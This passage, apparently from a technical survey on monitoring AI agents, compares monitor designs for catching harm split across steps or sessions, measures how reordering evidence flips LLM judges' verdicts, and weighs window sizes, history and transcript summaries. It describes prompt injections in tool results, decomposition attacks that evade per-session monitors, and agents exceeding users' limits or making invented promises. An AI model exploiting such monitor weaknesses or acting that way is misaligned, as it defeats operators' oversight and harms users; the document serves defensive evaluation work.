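The intent monitor also flagged the refusals, giving them average scores between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 on nine of the ten models that ran it. A typical refusal explains what the requests seem to be leading to, such as fraud, and a monitor rating the overall purpose of the tasks will treat this as confirmation that the purpose is harmful. For an operator who wants to stop harmful actions rather than find malicious users, flagging a refusal prevents nothing and uses up a reviewer's time.

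The results on the benchmark's second part follow the same pattern. It contains 2,828 transcripts in which a tool result includes an instruction planted by an outsider. The agent obeys the instruction in the harmful transcripts and ignores it in the harmless ones. The intent monitor's AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, because the planted instruction appears in both sets of transcripts. The action monitor's AUC was 0.985. Asking about the agent's action instead of the overall intent lowered AUC on split harm by only 0.008, so it is the better choice for a monitor that has to handle both split harm and cases like these.

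### When the pieces are in separate sessions

A monitor that reads the whole transcript so far can catch split harm only if all the pieces are in that transcript. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a real operation whose organisers divided it into "small, seemingly innocent" tasks for separate agent sessions. Anthropic identified it by connecting evidence across those sessions. In the paper's simulations, a monitor that grouped related transcripts had higher recall than one that scored each transcript alone, and it flagged the harm earlier. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

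In a study that Xu cites, a monitor that kept a record of suspicious changes did better on harm built up across sessions than monitors that were only shown more history.

The monitor can't reread everything each time, so it matters what goes into the record. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three approaches on 336 scenarios, using the same model throughout. Judging each session alone gave a recall of 44.6%. Keeping the 20 most suspicious-looking messages from a user's whole history raised it to 72.0%. In the third approach, experts list the components that each known type of harm requires, and a model keeps an inventory of those the agent has produced for each user. The monitor flags a user once their inventory contains a set share of the components on any list. Recall was 75.0%, and about 95% of the flags were correct.

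If about half the scenarios were harmful, the gap between 72% and 75% is only five cases, which is weak evidence that the inventory works better than the list of messages. The inventory has a clearer advantage in principle, because a component stays on it however many harmless sessions follow. A running total for each recipient would keep track of the bookkeeping agent's payments in the same way. But an inventory can detect only the harms that someone has broken down into components in advance.

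Every such record also depends on knowing which sessions belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that splitting one operation across several records can let it go undetected, and that merging unrelated requests into one record can make harmless users look harmful.

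## Testing a monitor on the same evidence in a different order

Software that shows a monitor a record of earlier steps or sessions has to put the contents in some order. When the bookkeeping agent proposes its second payment, a gate might receive four items: the $5,000 rule, the list of earlier payments, the manager's approvals and the proposed payment. These can go into the prompt in 24 orders, all with the same information. If the monitor's verdict changes with the order, it depends partly on how the software happened to assemble the prompt.

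*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested seven language models that judge an agent's proposed actions. When only the order of the evidence changed, six of them changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions.

### Noninterference, influence and the floor

Bounite and Iklassov call a detail of a run content-free if it does not appear in the claim under test and carries no information about the system under test. The order of the gate's four items is content-free, but the order of an approval and a payment is not, because it affects whether the payment was legitimate.

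Their requirement, decision noninterference, adapts a principle from computer security: an untrusted input must not influence a trusted output. Let y(c, n) be the verdict on case c when the content-free details take the value n. Then for every case and any two values n and n′:

y(c, n) and y(c, n′) must have the same probability distribution

If a monitor always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a single verdict that changes with the order of the evidence violates the requirement. If its answers vary between tries, only the probability of each verdict has to stay the same across orders.

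The influence of a change from n to n′ shows how far a monitor is from meeting the requirement:

I(n, n′) = (cases whose verdict differs between n and n′) / (cases with a verdict in both runs)

Influence is the share of verdicts that change when the evidence is reordered, and the floor is the share that change between two runs on identical input. Suppose a gate checks 50 proposed payments and blocks 10. When it runs again on the same input, one verdict changes, so the floor is 1/50, or 2%. When the evidence is reordered, the gate allows three payments it had first blocked and blocks three it had first allowed. The influence is 6/50, or 12%, but the gate still blocks 10 payments, so a tester who compared only the totals would miss the effect.

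Floors vary a lot between systems. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three models each judged samples of agent behaviour three times, at the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all three verdicts matched on 94.0% to 98.8% of the 84 samples judged for safety. The floor can also depend on the server. In one of Bounite and Iklassov's control tests of an agent, repeats on one running copy of the model gave identical results, but a second copy with the same settings gave different results in 116 of 397 cases. A tester should therefore measure the floor on the same server as the reordered runs.

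Order can still matter when the measured influence is no higher than the floor. If a monitor flags a transcript with probability 0.5 in one order and 0.6 in another, verdicts from the two orders differ half the time, and so do two verdicts from the first order. To detect the shift, the tester has to run each order many times and compare how often the monitor flags the transcript.

### How seven judges responded to reordered evidence

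The 98 actions are tool calls with real consequences from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Bounite and Iklassov did not select them by outcome. They gave each judge a packet containing the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and the judge had to answer "allow", "ask" (refer the call to the user) or "block". They shuffled the parts of the packet without changing the text within each part, so the turns of the conversation stayed in order.

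Five judges saw each packet in eleven orders, K2-Horizon-375B in nine and Gemini 3.8 Flash in seven. The two middle columns count the actions on which a judge switched only between the two answers named:

| Judge | Decision changed across orders | Only allow/ask | Only allow/block | Changed across identical repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 0 | 7 | 1 of 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 0 | 17 | 0 of 98 |
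| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 0 | 25 | 4 of 97 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 59 | 5 | 0 of 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 3 | 70 | 2 of 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 72 | 11 | 0 of 98 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 76 | 10 | 0 of 98 |

The percentages depend on how many orders a judge saw. If a judge gives its less common answer in 10% of orders, its answers to two random orders will differ 18% of the time, but its answers to eleven will include at least one disagreement 69% of the time. Gemini saw only seven orders, so its 7% is not directly comparable with the other figures. When Bounite and Iklassov counted only those seven orders for every judge, Gemini was still the most stable, and the others changed their decision on 13% to 85% of the actions.

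Comparing pairs of tries is fairer. When the same evidence came in two random orders, Gemini changed its decision on 3% of the actions, and the other six judges changed theirs on 7% to 47%. When a judge saw the same packet twice, it changed its decision on at most 2.8% of the actions, so random variation between tries can't explain most of the changes.

The pair figure is the better guide when the order is just a by-product of how the software works. If the party that wants approval also assembles the evidence, the figure across all orders matters more, because that party gains from whichever order is most favourable. Of the actions they did not allow in the standard order, the six less stable judges allowed 71% to 86% in at least one random order. Gemini allowed two of six. Some of these shares are based on very few actions, only five for Qwen3.8-27B.

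When the three most stable judges did change a verdict, they always switched between allowing an action and blocking it. Gemma, Llama and Mistral-Nemo mostly switched between allowing an action and asking a person to check it. That is less drastic, but it can still matter because the order of the evidence then determines whether the action goes ahead unchecked.

The 98 actions have no agreed correct decisions, so the study can't measure recall or the false-positive rate. It also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026 as judges, which could be less sensitive to evidence order.

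### One fixed order

The remedy that takes the least compute is a canonical order, where the gate's software always sorts the evidence the same way, for example alphabetically, before the judge reads it. This takes one call per decision, and the order of submission no longer matters.

Using a standard order makes the verdict consistent, but not necessarily correct. Suppose a judge wrongly allows the bookkeeping agent's second payment in 3 of the 24 orders and blocks it in the other 21. If the standard order is one of those three, the gate will make the same mistake every time. Depending on which of the seven judges was used, the decision in the standard order differed from the most common decision in the random orders for 2% to 48% of the actions.

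A sorting rule can also favour one outcome systematically, as Bounite and Iklassov found when they tested agents on Agent Security Bench. Each of its 400 cases offers an agent two ordinary tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. All the attackers' tools have names that start with a capital letter, and all the ordinary tools have lower-case names. Standard computer sorting puts capitals first, so a sorted list always starts with the attacker's tool. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 29.5% of attacks succeeded when the list was in reverse order and 48.2% when it was sorted. Its attack success rate differed from Mistral-Nemo-12B's by only 0.4 points with reversed lists, but was 12.6 points higher with sorted lists. For four of the seven agents, the rate changed by at most 2.5 points.

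By default, the benchmark's tool order depends on a random number that Python draws each time it starts. Changing that number altered up to 17% of an agent's results, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the agent's overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points. In all 5,439 comparisons where two different numbers gave a case the same tool order, the result was also the same.

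Other benchmarks show similar effects. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, shuffling the tool descriptions substantially changed the results on tasks where the tools were of little use. The benchmark now lists the tools alphabetically, which makes results easier to compare, but they still depend on that order. In *History Anchors* (2026), rearranging a list of four possible actions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices from 76% to 47%.

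### Several orders that must agree

The other remedy is to show the judge the same evidence in several random orders and accept a decision only if its answers match. The evaluator, not the party requesting approval, chooses the orders. If the answers differ, the gate abstains and either refers the action to a person or denies it. The gate has to reuse the orders when someone resubmits a request, because new ones would give the request another chance to pass.

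Suppose a judge allows a certain payment in 80% of orders and blocks it in 20%. With one random order per evaluation, two evaluations contradict each other 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the judge must instead reach the same decision in three random orders, the gate allows the payment 51.2% of the time (0.8³), blocks it 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and otherwise abstains. Two such evaluations reach opposite decisions only about 0.8% of the time, but each has a 48% chance of ending without a decision.

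Bounite and Iklassov estimated the effect from the judges' recorded answers:

| Judge | Contradictions with one order | Contradictions when three must agree | Abstentions when three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 1% | 57% |
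| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 2% | 57% |

The method triples the number of calls, and the abstentions may be a bigger burden than the extra calls. A company could send 5% to 11% of its agents' actions to a person, but few could send more than half. Accepting the majority of the three answers nearly eliminates abstentions for the three most stable judges, though 2% to 5% of their decisions still contradict each other. For the other four judges, 17% to 28% do.

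A live test with Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. When Bounite and Iklassov submitted each action in two different orders, the judge on its own gave different decisions for 41 of the 98 actions. The gate with three fixed orders gave the same result both times for all 98, but it abstained in about half of the evaluations.

Agreement across orders is only weak evidence that a decision is correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order reversed. Choices that stayed the same matched the reference answer for 60% to 69% of the pairs, compared with 47% to 51% for choices that changed. Roughly a third of the stable choices were still wrong, so an agreement check can't replace a test on matched pairs.

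### Comparing two monitors

The order of the evidence can also affect which of two monitors looks better. If reordering changes a share I_A of monitor A's verdicts and I_B of monitor B's, the difference between their scores can change by at most

I_A + I_B

Suppose monitor A flags 102 of 120 harmful transcripts and monitor B flags 96, a gap of 5 percentage points. Putting the evidence in another order changes six of A's verdicts and five of B's, which could change the gap by at most 11/120, or about 9 points. A's lead is smaller than that, so an order that changed as many verdicts could put B ahead if nearly all the changes favoured B.

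This worst-case limit can hide real differences because changes usually go in both directions and partly cancel out. On Agent Security Bench, a defence that repeats the agent's task after every tool result lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points in one pair of runs and 1.8 in another, both far below the limit of 25.8 points. Bounite and Iklassov then ran the agent with and without the defence under the same eight new sets of tool orders. The defence lowered the rate in all eight, by 4.8 points on average. A tester comparing two monitors can likewise give both the same set of orders and average the results.

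### Reordering the steps of a transcript

Bounite and Iklassov reorder the evidence for a single decision. They exclude conversation turns because the order of the turns affects their meaning. The order of many steps in a transcript also affects their meaning, so a fair test can use only orders that leave the meaning unchanged.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of how such reordering affects a language model that monitors agent transcripts for harm. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests models that judge agent transcripts by altering the transcripts in nine ways, such as corrupting a tool's result or removing a step, but none of these alterations reorders the transcript.

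The closest result comes from a much smaller model with a different task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a network to predict from an agent's actions and their results whether the agent would complete its task. A version that received each step's position had an AUC of 0.814 with the steps in order and 0.811 with them shuffled, so it made almost no use of their order. A version without positions had an AUC of 0.906 and became the final design.

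A monitor built like that would meet the reordering requirement because it ignores order. But it would also give the same score whether a manager approved the bookkeeping agent's payment before or after the money went out. A reordering test should therefore include some pairs in which changing the order makes the run harmful, and the monitor's score should change for those pairs.

Language models can tolerate shuffled text in some other tasks. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), two models extracted answers from written reasoning on hard science questions just as accurately after the lines had been shuffled. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a model given past agent transcripts as examples did about as well when the transcripts' middle steps were in random order. Neither finding shows that a monitor's individual verdicts would stay the same, because changes can cancel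 out in the average accuracy. For example, Gemma-3-27B's results changed in 7% of the Agent Security Bench cases, but its attack success rate stayed at 8.2%.

A tester could fill the gap by running the monitor on matched transcripts that present the same evidence in several equivalent orders, and on unchanged copies to measure how often the verdict changes without any reordering. Keeping the harmful steps in place and reordering only the others would separate the effect of sequence from the effect of where the harmful steps appear in a long transcript. The tester should count changed verdicts separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. Even if the monitor's verdict did not change between two orders for any of 120 harmful transcripts, the true share of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 2.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and untested orders could have a larger effect.

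## Choosing how many steps the monitor judges at once

Whoever sets up a monitor has to decide how many actions each verdict covers and what else the monitor can read. These choices are separate, though easy to confuse. In the bookkeeping run, for example, a gate could judge only the second payment, whether or not it can also read the 149 steps before it.

| Arrangement | What one verdict covers | What else the monitor reads |
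|---|---|---|
| Single action | The second payment | The agent's instructions |
| Action with history | The second payment | The instructions and the 149 earlier steps |
| Window of planned actions | The payment and the next few actions | The instructions and the steps already taken |
| Full transcript | All 202 steps | The instructions |

### Informedness

Comparing these arrangements by recall alone would favour whichever one makes the monitor flag most often. Informedness, also called Youden's J, takes account of both kinds of error:

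J = recall − false-positive rate

Informedness (J) is recall minus the false positive rate. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½J, so an informedness of 0.6 is a balanced accuracy of 80%. Informedness doesn't depend on how common harm is in the test set, but it gives a point of recall the same weight as a point of false positive rate, and few operators would weight them equally.

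### Approving several planned actions together

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested six models as gates that approve an agent's planned actions before they run. The agent served customers of an online shop in one setting and worked across several apps in the other, called AppWorld. The researchers took correct sequences of actions and replaced one action in each with a wrong one, such as cancelling another customer's order or exchanging an item for a version nobody had requested. They kept only replacements that the software would accept, so a simple format check could not have caught them. They paired each faulty sequence with a matching one that had the correct action in the same place.

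The gate had to accept or reject a window of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 planned actions, and the action that differed between the twins always came last. The fault and the task therefore stayed the same while the window grew. The first four columns below are for Llama-3.3-70B in the shop setting:

| Actions in the window | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness | Informedness with results restored | Informedness of Claude Opus 4.8 |
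|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 0.599 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 0.542 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 0.450 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 0.490 | 0.000 |

Llama's recall was highest with eight-action windows, but at that length it also rejected 29 of the 31 correct windows, so its informedness fell from 0.602 at two actions to 0.035 at eight. Each false-positive rate is imprecise because there were only 31 correct windows (the 95% interval at two actions is 9% to 36%), but the fall in informedness is far too large to be chance.

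All six models had their highest informedness when judging one or two actions at a time, in both settings. In the shop setting, Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly perfect on single actions but rejected every window of eight, correct or not. A stricter threshold would not have restored its performance, because when the researchers asked it for scores instead of verdicts, its AUC fell from 0.9995 on single actions to 0.786 on windows of eight. In AppWorld, most models' AUC changed little between two and eight actions, so more of the loss there may come from a shifting threshold.

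Llama did better with two actions than with one because it rejected 42% of correct single actions, sometimes claiming that two identical lists of items didn't match. Han and colleagues suggest that one extra step of context prevents such mistakes. But in their own control test, adding meaningless filler to the one-action prompt also cut the false-positive rate, from 42% to 23%, which casts some doubt on that explanation. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that two actions will be better than one for another monitor.

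### The results that longer windows left out

Prompts with longer windows contained the same actions as those with shorter ones but fewer results. All the actions before the fault had run in the original recording. For a window of one, the gate received them as history, with their results. For a window of eight, the last seven were presented as planned actions that had not yet run, so the researchers removed their results. The median prompt length fell from 4,927 tokens to 3,264 as the window grew.

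The gate was instructed not to treat a missing result as evidence of error, but it often did. Missing evidence was the stated reason for 26% of Llama's rejections of correct windows of one or two actions, and for 59% of its rejections of correct windows of five or eight. In one case the model rejected a correct exchange because the order "has not been observed yet".

To test this explanation, Han and colleagues put the recorded results back into the windows. With eight actions per window, Llama's false-positive rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and its informedness rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Recall fell from 97.0% to 78.0%, which shows that much of the earlier recall had come from rejecting nearly everything. When they replaced the lost tokens with filler text instead, the false-positive rate stayed high, at 96.8%, which rules out prompt length as the cause.

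Restoring the results helped less in AppWorld. Informedness when the gate judged eight actions at once rose from 0.185 to 0.349, but stayed below the 0.501 for single actions. About 44% of the restored results there were empty, so they gave the gate less information. The rest of the loss has no established cause.

A gate can't normally get these results, because the actions have not happened yet. Han and colleagues had another model predict them. With a window of eight actions, the predictions raised informedness in the shop setting to only 0.082, the same as meaningless text of equal length. The practical alternative is to run the earlier actions first and judge the next one with their real results in view, which means using a shorter window.

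### False alarms over a whole task

The 93.5% false-positive rate probably overstates what an operator would see. When Llama judged an agent's own correct plans, after all earlier actions had been executed, it wrongly rejected 9% of single actions, 22% of two-action plans and about 28% of plans with three, five or eight actions. The researchers had no matching set of faulty plans at these lengths, so the informedness in this more realistic case is unknown.

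Longer windows also give a gate fewer chances to stop a correct task. It has eight chances if it judges eight actions separately and one if it judges them together. If its errors were independent, an agent's correct eight-action plan would pass eight separate checks 46% of the time (0.908⁸) and a single check 72% of the time. After allowing for errors that cluster in the same tasks, Han and colleagues estimate 68% for the separate checks, close to the 72% for a single check. On the original correct sequences, however, they estimate that 56% of eight-action tasks would pass in windows of two, 13% one action at a time and 6.5% in a single window.

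Longer windows also cost less. In their measurements, each call to the gate uses about 655 tokens of fixed text plus 135 for each action, so a window of L actions costs

655/L + 135 tokens per action

The formula gives 790 tokens for a window of one step, about 463 for two and 217 for eight. Most of the saving comes from the first doubling. The formula leaves out the history, which can make each call several times longer, so making fewer calls saves even more.

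### A separate verdict for each action

A gate can read several planned actions and still judge each one separately. Han and colleagues had Llama judge windows of eight actions this way in the shop setting. It rejected at least one action in 93.5% of the correct windows, but accepted 4.2 actions on average before its first rejection. If the agent ran those accepted actions and then planned again, 52% of the correct actions would run. If the gate discarded the whole window after any rejection, only 6.5% would run. Either gate would let the faulty final action run in 1.5% of cases, because that action runs only if the gate accepts every action in the window.

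Separate verdicts may also help when the fault is not at the end. When asked for one verdict on eight actions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-14B, caught every fault in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth. The main results therefore overstate how well long windows would work in use, where a fault can occur anywhere.

Giving the gate a third option, to defer its decision, did not solve the problem. Llama deferred on 61% of correct eight-action windows, and its informedness on the windows it did decide was only 0.177.

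### Judging one action with its history

Caldwell and colleagues had the monitor judge one action at a time and varied only what it could read, using five different views. Five professional penetration testers labelled each of 4,897 tool calls as within or outside the limits in the user's request. All five agreed on 88.1% of the calls, and a majority labelled 7.7% as violations. Eight models then judged every call in each view.

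As noted earlier, most of the models caught almost nothing without the user's request (the median recall was 0.5%). Once they had the request, adding the agent's earlier calls, without their results, helped some models and hurt others:

| Gate | Recall, request only | Recall, with earlier calls | False-positive rate, request only | False-positive rate, with earlier calls | Informedness, request only | Informedness, with earlier calls |
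|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 87% | 10% | 7% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 86% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 43% | 9% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% | 76% | 13% | 16% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The false-positive rates can be calculated from the published recall, the share of calls flagged and the 7.7% violation rate. GLM-5.2 raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer violations, while GPT-5.4-mini got worse on both. Opus and Sonnet raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations.

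Much of Sonnet's fall in recall from 81% to 43% may reflect a change in how readily the model flags calls rather than a loss of ability. If its suspicion scores for harmless and harmful calls follow normal distributions with the same spread, the error rates put the two averages 2.2 standard deviations apart with the request alone and 1.8 apart with the earlier calls. If an operator could then lower the flagging threshold until the false-positive rate returned to 9%, recall would rise to about 67%. Caldwell and colleagues collected only yes-or-no verdicts, so nobody can check this estimate against actual scores.

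The way they recorded the transcripts may also have contributed. The agents ran without a gate, so the history could include earlier unblocked violations, and a model might take these as a sign that such calls were allowed. In real use, a working gate would have blocked many of them. Sonnet also produced 27 of the 100 transcripts, and the researchers can't rule out that it judged its own work more leniently. They ran each combination of model and view only once, so small differences between views mean little.

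### A few recent steps

Showing the gate only the last few steps is a compromise that takes less compute. In *StepShield*, Felicia and colleagues varied how much history a language-model judge saw. Recall was 58% with the current step alone, 60% with three earlier steps added, 62% with five, and 60% with the whole history. Five earlier steps also gave the best timing. But the differences are small, and these recalls are far below the 95% in the benchmark's main comparison, so five is at most a reasonable value to try.

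A short window can also raise false alarms without adding much recall. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested monitors on 72 transcripts in which harm builds up over several steps, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. A judge that saw one action at a time had a recall of 52.6% and a false-positive rate of 38.2%. When the judge saw the three most recent actions, these rates rose to 57.9% and 47.1%, so informedness fell from 0.14 to 0.11. There is no sign that the window helped, but the sample is too small to show that it made the judge worse.

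Their own monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read and the most powerful tool it has used. It reached 94.7% recall with 11.8% false positives, which seems to favour a record over a short window, but this result can't show how much the record contributed. The monitor was also given each transcript's task type, and two of the four types contained nearly all the violations. Across the full collection of 357 transcripts, flagging every transcript of those two types would have given 97% recall and 12% false positives.

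### Judging a run by its final answer

A monitor that reads only the user's request and the agent's final answer has much less evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such a monitor misses at a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then copied them and added one fault to each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final answer unchanged.

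On those four kinds of fault, a monitor based on Qwen2.5-14B had a recall of 34% to 76% when it read only the request and the answer. It can't have been detecting the faults, because it received identical text for each faulty run and its correct twin. It flagged both equally often, so its informedness on the matched pairs was 0. When the same model could see every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

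Mohammadi also varied the monitor's instructions separately from what it could see. When the monitor saw every step but had to judge only the final answer, its informedness on the hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. With the final-answer instruction, it still caught every refund that was unauthorised or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases where the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy.

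Telling the monitor to check the steps did not make it check the answer carefully. In 50 runs, the agent ended with an invented promise in one of four wordings. The monitor caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one miss, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run, and the monitor went through all the steps and declared the run correct. An operator who cares about false statements to customers may need a separate check that compares the answer with the results.

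The perfect score on hidden faults came from short, scripted runs in which each fault broke one rule at one step. When a language model acted as the agent, the monitor that checked each step flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule-based program had marked as faulty, and 4 of the 47 that the program had passed. Recall alone is also an unreliable measure, because a smaller monitor, Llama-3.1-8B, caught 99% of the faults in the main test by flagging 397 of the 400 transcripts.

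### Why history can help with split harm

On split tasks, Pramod and colleagues found that monitors did better when they saw the conversation so far than when they saw a single message. This is consistent with monitors doing worse with longer windows and added history in other tests, because the tests differ in the type of harm, whether the monitor can see results, and the question it has to answer.

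In the main shop test, the fault is in one action, and a gate can compare that action with the customer's request. Most violations in the penetration-testing transcripts are similar, because the user has explicitly forbidden a machine or action. Earlier steps may help interpret such an action, but they are seldom the reason it is wrong. When harm is split across several steps, the earlier steps often are the reason, as with the bookkeeping agent's two payments.

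A monitor that reads the conversation so far sees the results of earlier actions, which the long windows in the shop test left out. It can still be asked to judge only the latest action, whereas the shop gate had to give one verdict on up to eight actions, and doubt about any of them was enough for a rejection.

Han and colleagues tested faults split into two parts, placed one, two or four steps apart. Short windows again performed best, but in all 100 cases the second part was harmful by itself, and Llama caught every case even when it could judge only that part. The test therefore doesn't cover faults whose pieces are all harmless alone, where a longer window should matter most.

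A gate can combine the two by reading the history but judging only the proposed action. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a small model to work this way. It receives the task, the access policy, a limited part of the history and the proposed action, then outputs "continue", "ask" or "stop". Its informedness across five benchmarks was 0.530, compared with 0.462 for the best earlier open model. Its special training may account for that lead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging one action with the history in view. The model may also miss split harm if the earlier pieces fall outside the part of the history it receives.

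### A procedure for choosing

The best number of steps to judge at once depends on the model, the agent's work and the harms that matter, so a tester has to measure it. A sensible starting point is to have the monitor judge one action at a time, given the request and the results of earlier steps.

1. For each harm, write down the evidence needed to recognise it. Any view that lacks part of this evidence is unsuitable for that harm, however well it scores on others.

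2. Build matched pairs for harms that lie in a single action and for harms split into pieces that are harmless alone. If a verdict will cover several actions, place the harm at the start, middle and end of the window.

3. Compare a few arrangements on the same pairs, such as the action with the request, the action with the last five steps, the action with its full history, and windows of two and five planned actions. Keep the question the same where possible, then test a change of question separately. Planned actions should have no results in the test if they will have none in use.

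4. Set each threshold on separate harmless runs, and report recall, false-positive rate and informedness for every arrangement. Also count how many complete harmless tasks get through without a false alarm, since arrangements with shorter windows make more calls.

5. Weigh the two errors by their costs. If a share π of actions is harmful, a missed harm costs M and a false alarm costs A, the value of a gate compared with having none is proportional to

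 recall − w × false-positive rate, where w = (1 − π)A / (πM)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the error rates of Claude Opus 4.8 in the table above still apply. If a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, w is about 1 and the request alone is better (0.82 against 0.77). If it is as bad as 250 false alarms, w is about 4 and adding the earlier calls is better (0.51 against 0.44).

6. Confirm the choice on tasks that played no part in making it. When Han and colleagues chose a length on some tasks and tested it on others, the three open models they used never needed more than two actions. Repeat the test whenever the model or the software that runs it changes. After an update to that software, the recall of Mohammadi's answer-only monitor moved by up to 54 points on faults it could not see, although its prompt was the same.

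## Condensing a transcript without losing the harmful pattern

To recognise harm split across a run, a monitor needs facts from steps that may be far apart, but monitors often do worse as the text they read gets longer. One way to address this is to give the monitor a shorter version of the transcript that keeps both the facts that make a run harmful and those that make it legitimate. If a manager had approved the bookkeeping agent's second payment, a summary that left out the approval would make a permitted run look like a breach.

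### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of the feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model first reduces each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcome. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and the model combines them, usually for a single user, into a report on the types of use and possible harms. The report cites representative interactions so that reviewers can check its conclusions against the originals, and it includes a harm rating that reviewers use to choose which reports to read.

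The method is meant to catch harm that is visible only across many requests. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and a single request isn't enough to tell which.

Anthropic staff compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. But if each summary has an independent 2% chance of lacking an important fact, and the harm is spread over seven interactions, all seven summaries would be complete only 87% of the time (0.98⁷).

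The loss could be larger for split harm, because the raters checked one interaction at a time. In the bookkeeping case, a rater could approve the summary "paid several suppliers, each under $5,000", even though it omits the recipient's name, which is needed to detect the breach.

Sumers and colleagues found the combined reports harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. When reviewers agreed that a report pointed to misuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample. This can expose false alarms, but not harm that the reports left out.

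A monitor can also build its summary during the run. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a model describes each action and the resulting change on the screen in a few words, and these descriptions replace the earlier screenshots. The model works in parallel with the agent, so it adds no delay, but any detail it leaves out is missing from every later check. A more limited option is to summarise only the tool results, as in one of the views Caldwell and colleagues tested.

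### Extract-and-evaluate

In an extract-and-evaluate monitor, an extractor selects steps, and an evaluator scores the run from those steps and the user's task. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi and colleagues tell the extractor to select at least ten steps, including any earlier or later ones needed to understand a suspicious action.

The evaluator gets the original text of each selected step, so no summariser can garble an amount or a name. The hard part is choosing the steps. If the extractor leaves out step 60 of the bookkeeping run because it looks routine, the evaluator sees only one payment of $3,000, which is within the limit.

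The extractor also has to read the full transcript, so it can miss a step in the middle just as an ordinary monitor can. On the short transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used, extraction did not improve recall over reading the whole conversation.

### A ledger of facts

A ledger is a fixed form that a model or program fills in from the transcript. A second model then judges the completed form without seeing the transcript. For the bookkeeping run, it could look like this:

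| Recipient | Payments | Total | Limit without approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | $3,000 (step 60), $3,000 (step 150) | $6,000 | $5,000 | None found |

This line contains everything needed to find the breach, and it stays the same length however many invoices the agent files in between. Without the "Approval" column, approved and unapproved payments would look the same. The total would also be wrong if the firm appeared under two names. If the agent emailed the supplier list to a competitor, a ledger of payments would not record it.

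### A provenance graph

To build a provenance graph, a program identifies the files, accounts or other objects that each step reads or changes, and links the step to each of them. Steps that use the same object are then connected through it. In the bookkeeping run, steps 60 and 150 both link to the outside firm's account, so they are only two links apart in the graph despite being 90 steps apart in the transcript.

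Some objects have too many connections. Every payment touches the company's own bank account, so following that link would bring back all the supplier payments. Other connections may be missing, for example if the firm has two accounts and nothing in the graph records that they have the same owner.

The bookkeeping graph would also need to store amounts and approvals, because links alone are not enough to establish harm. *AGATE* (2026) describes how individually legitimate operations can combine into a harmful one, depending on their order, their details and what the user authorised.

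### Ledgers on transcripts of over 50,000 tokens

Yang and colleagues tested ledgers on a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends, then pays them. They inserted four types of failure:

| Type | What the user wanted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Payment to a particular email address | Paid an address that differed by one letter |
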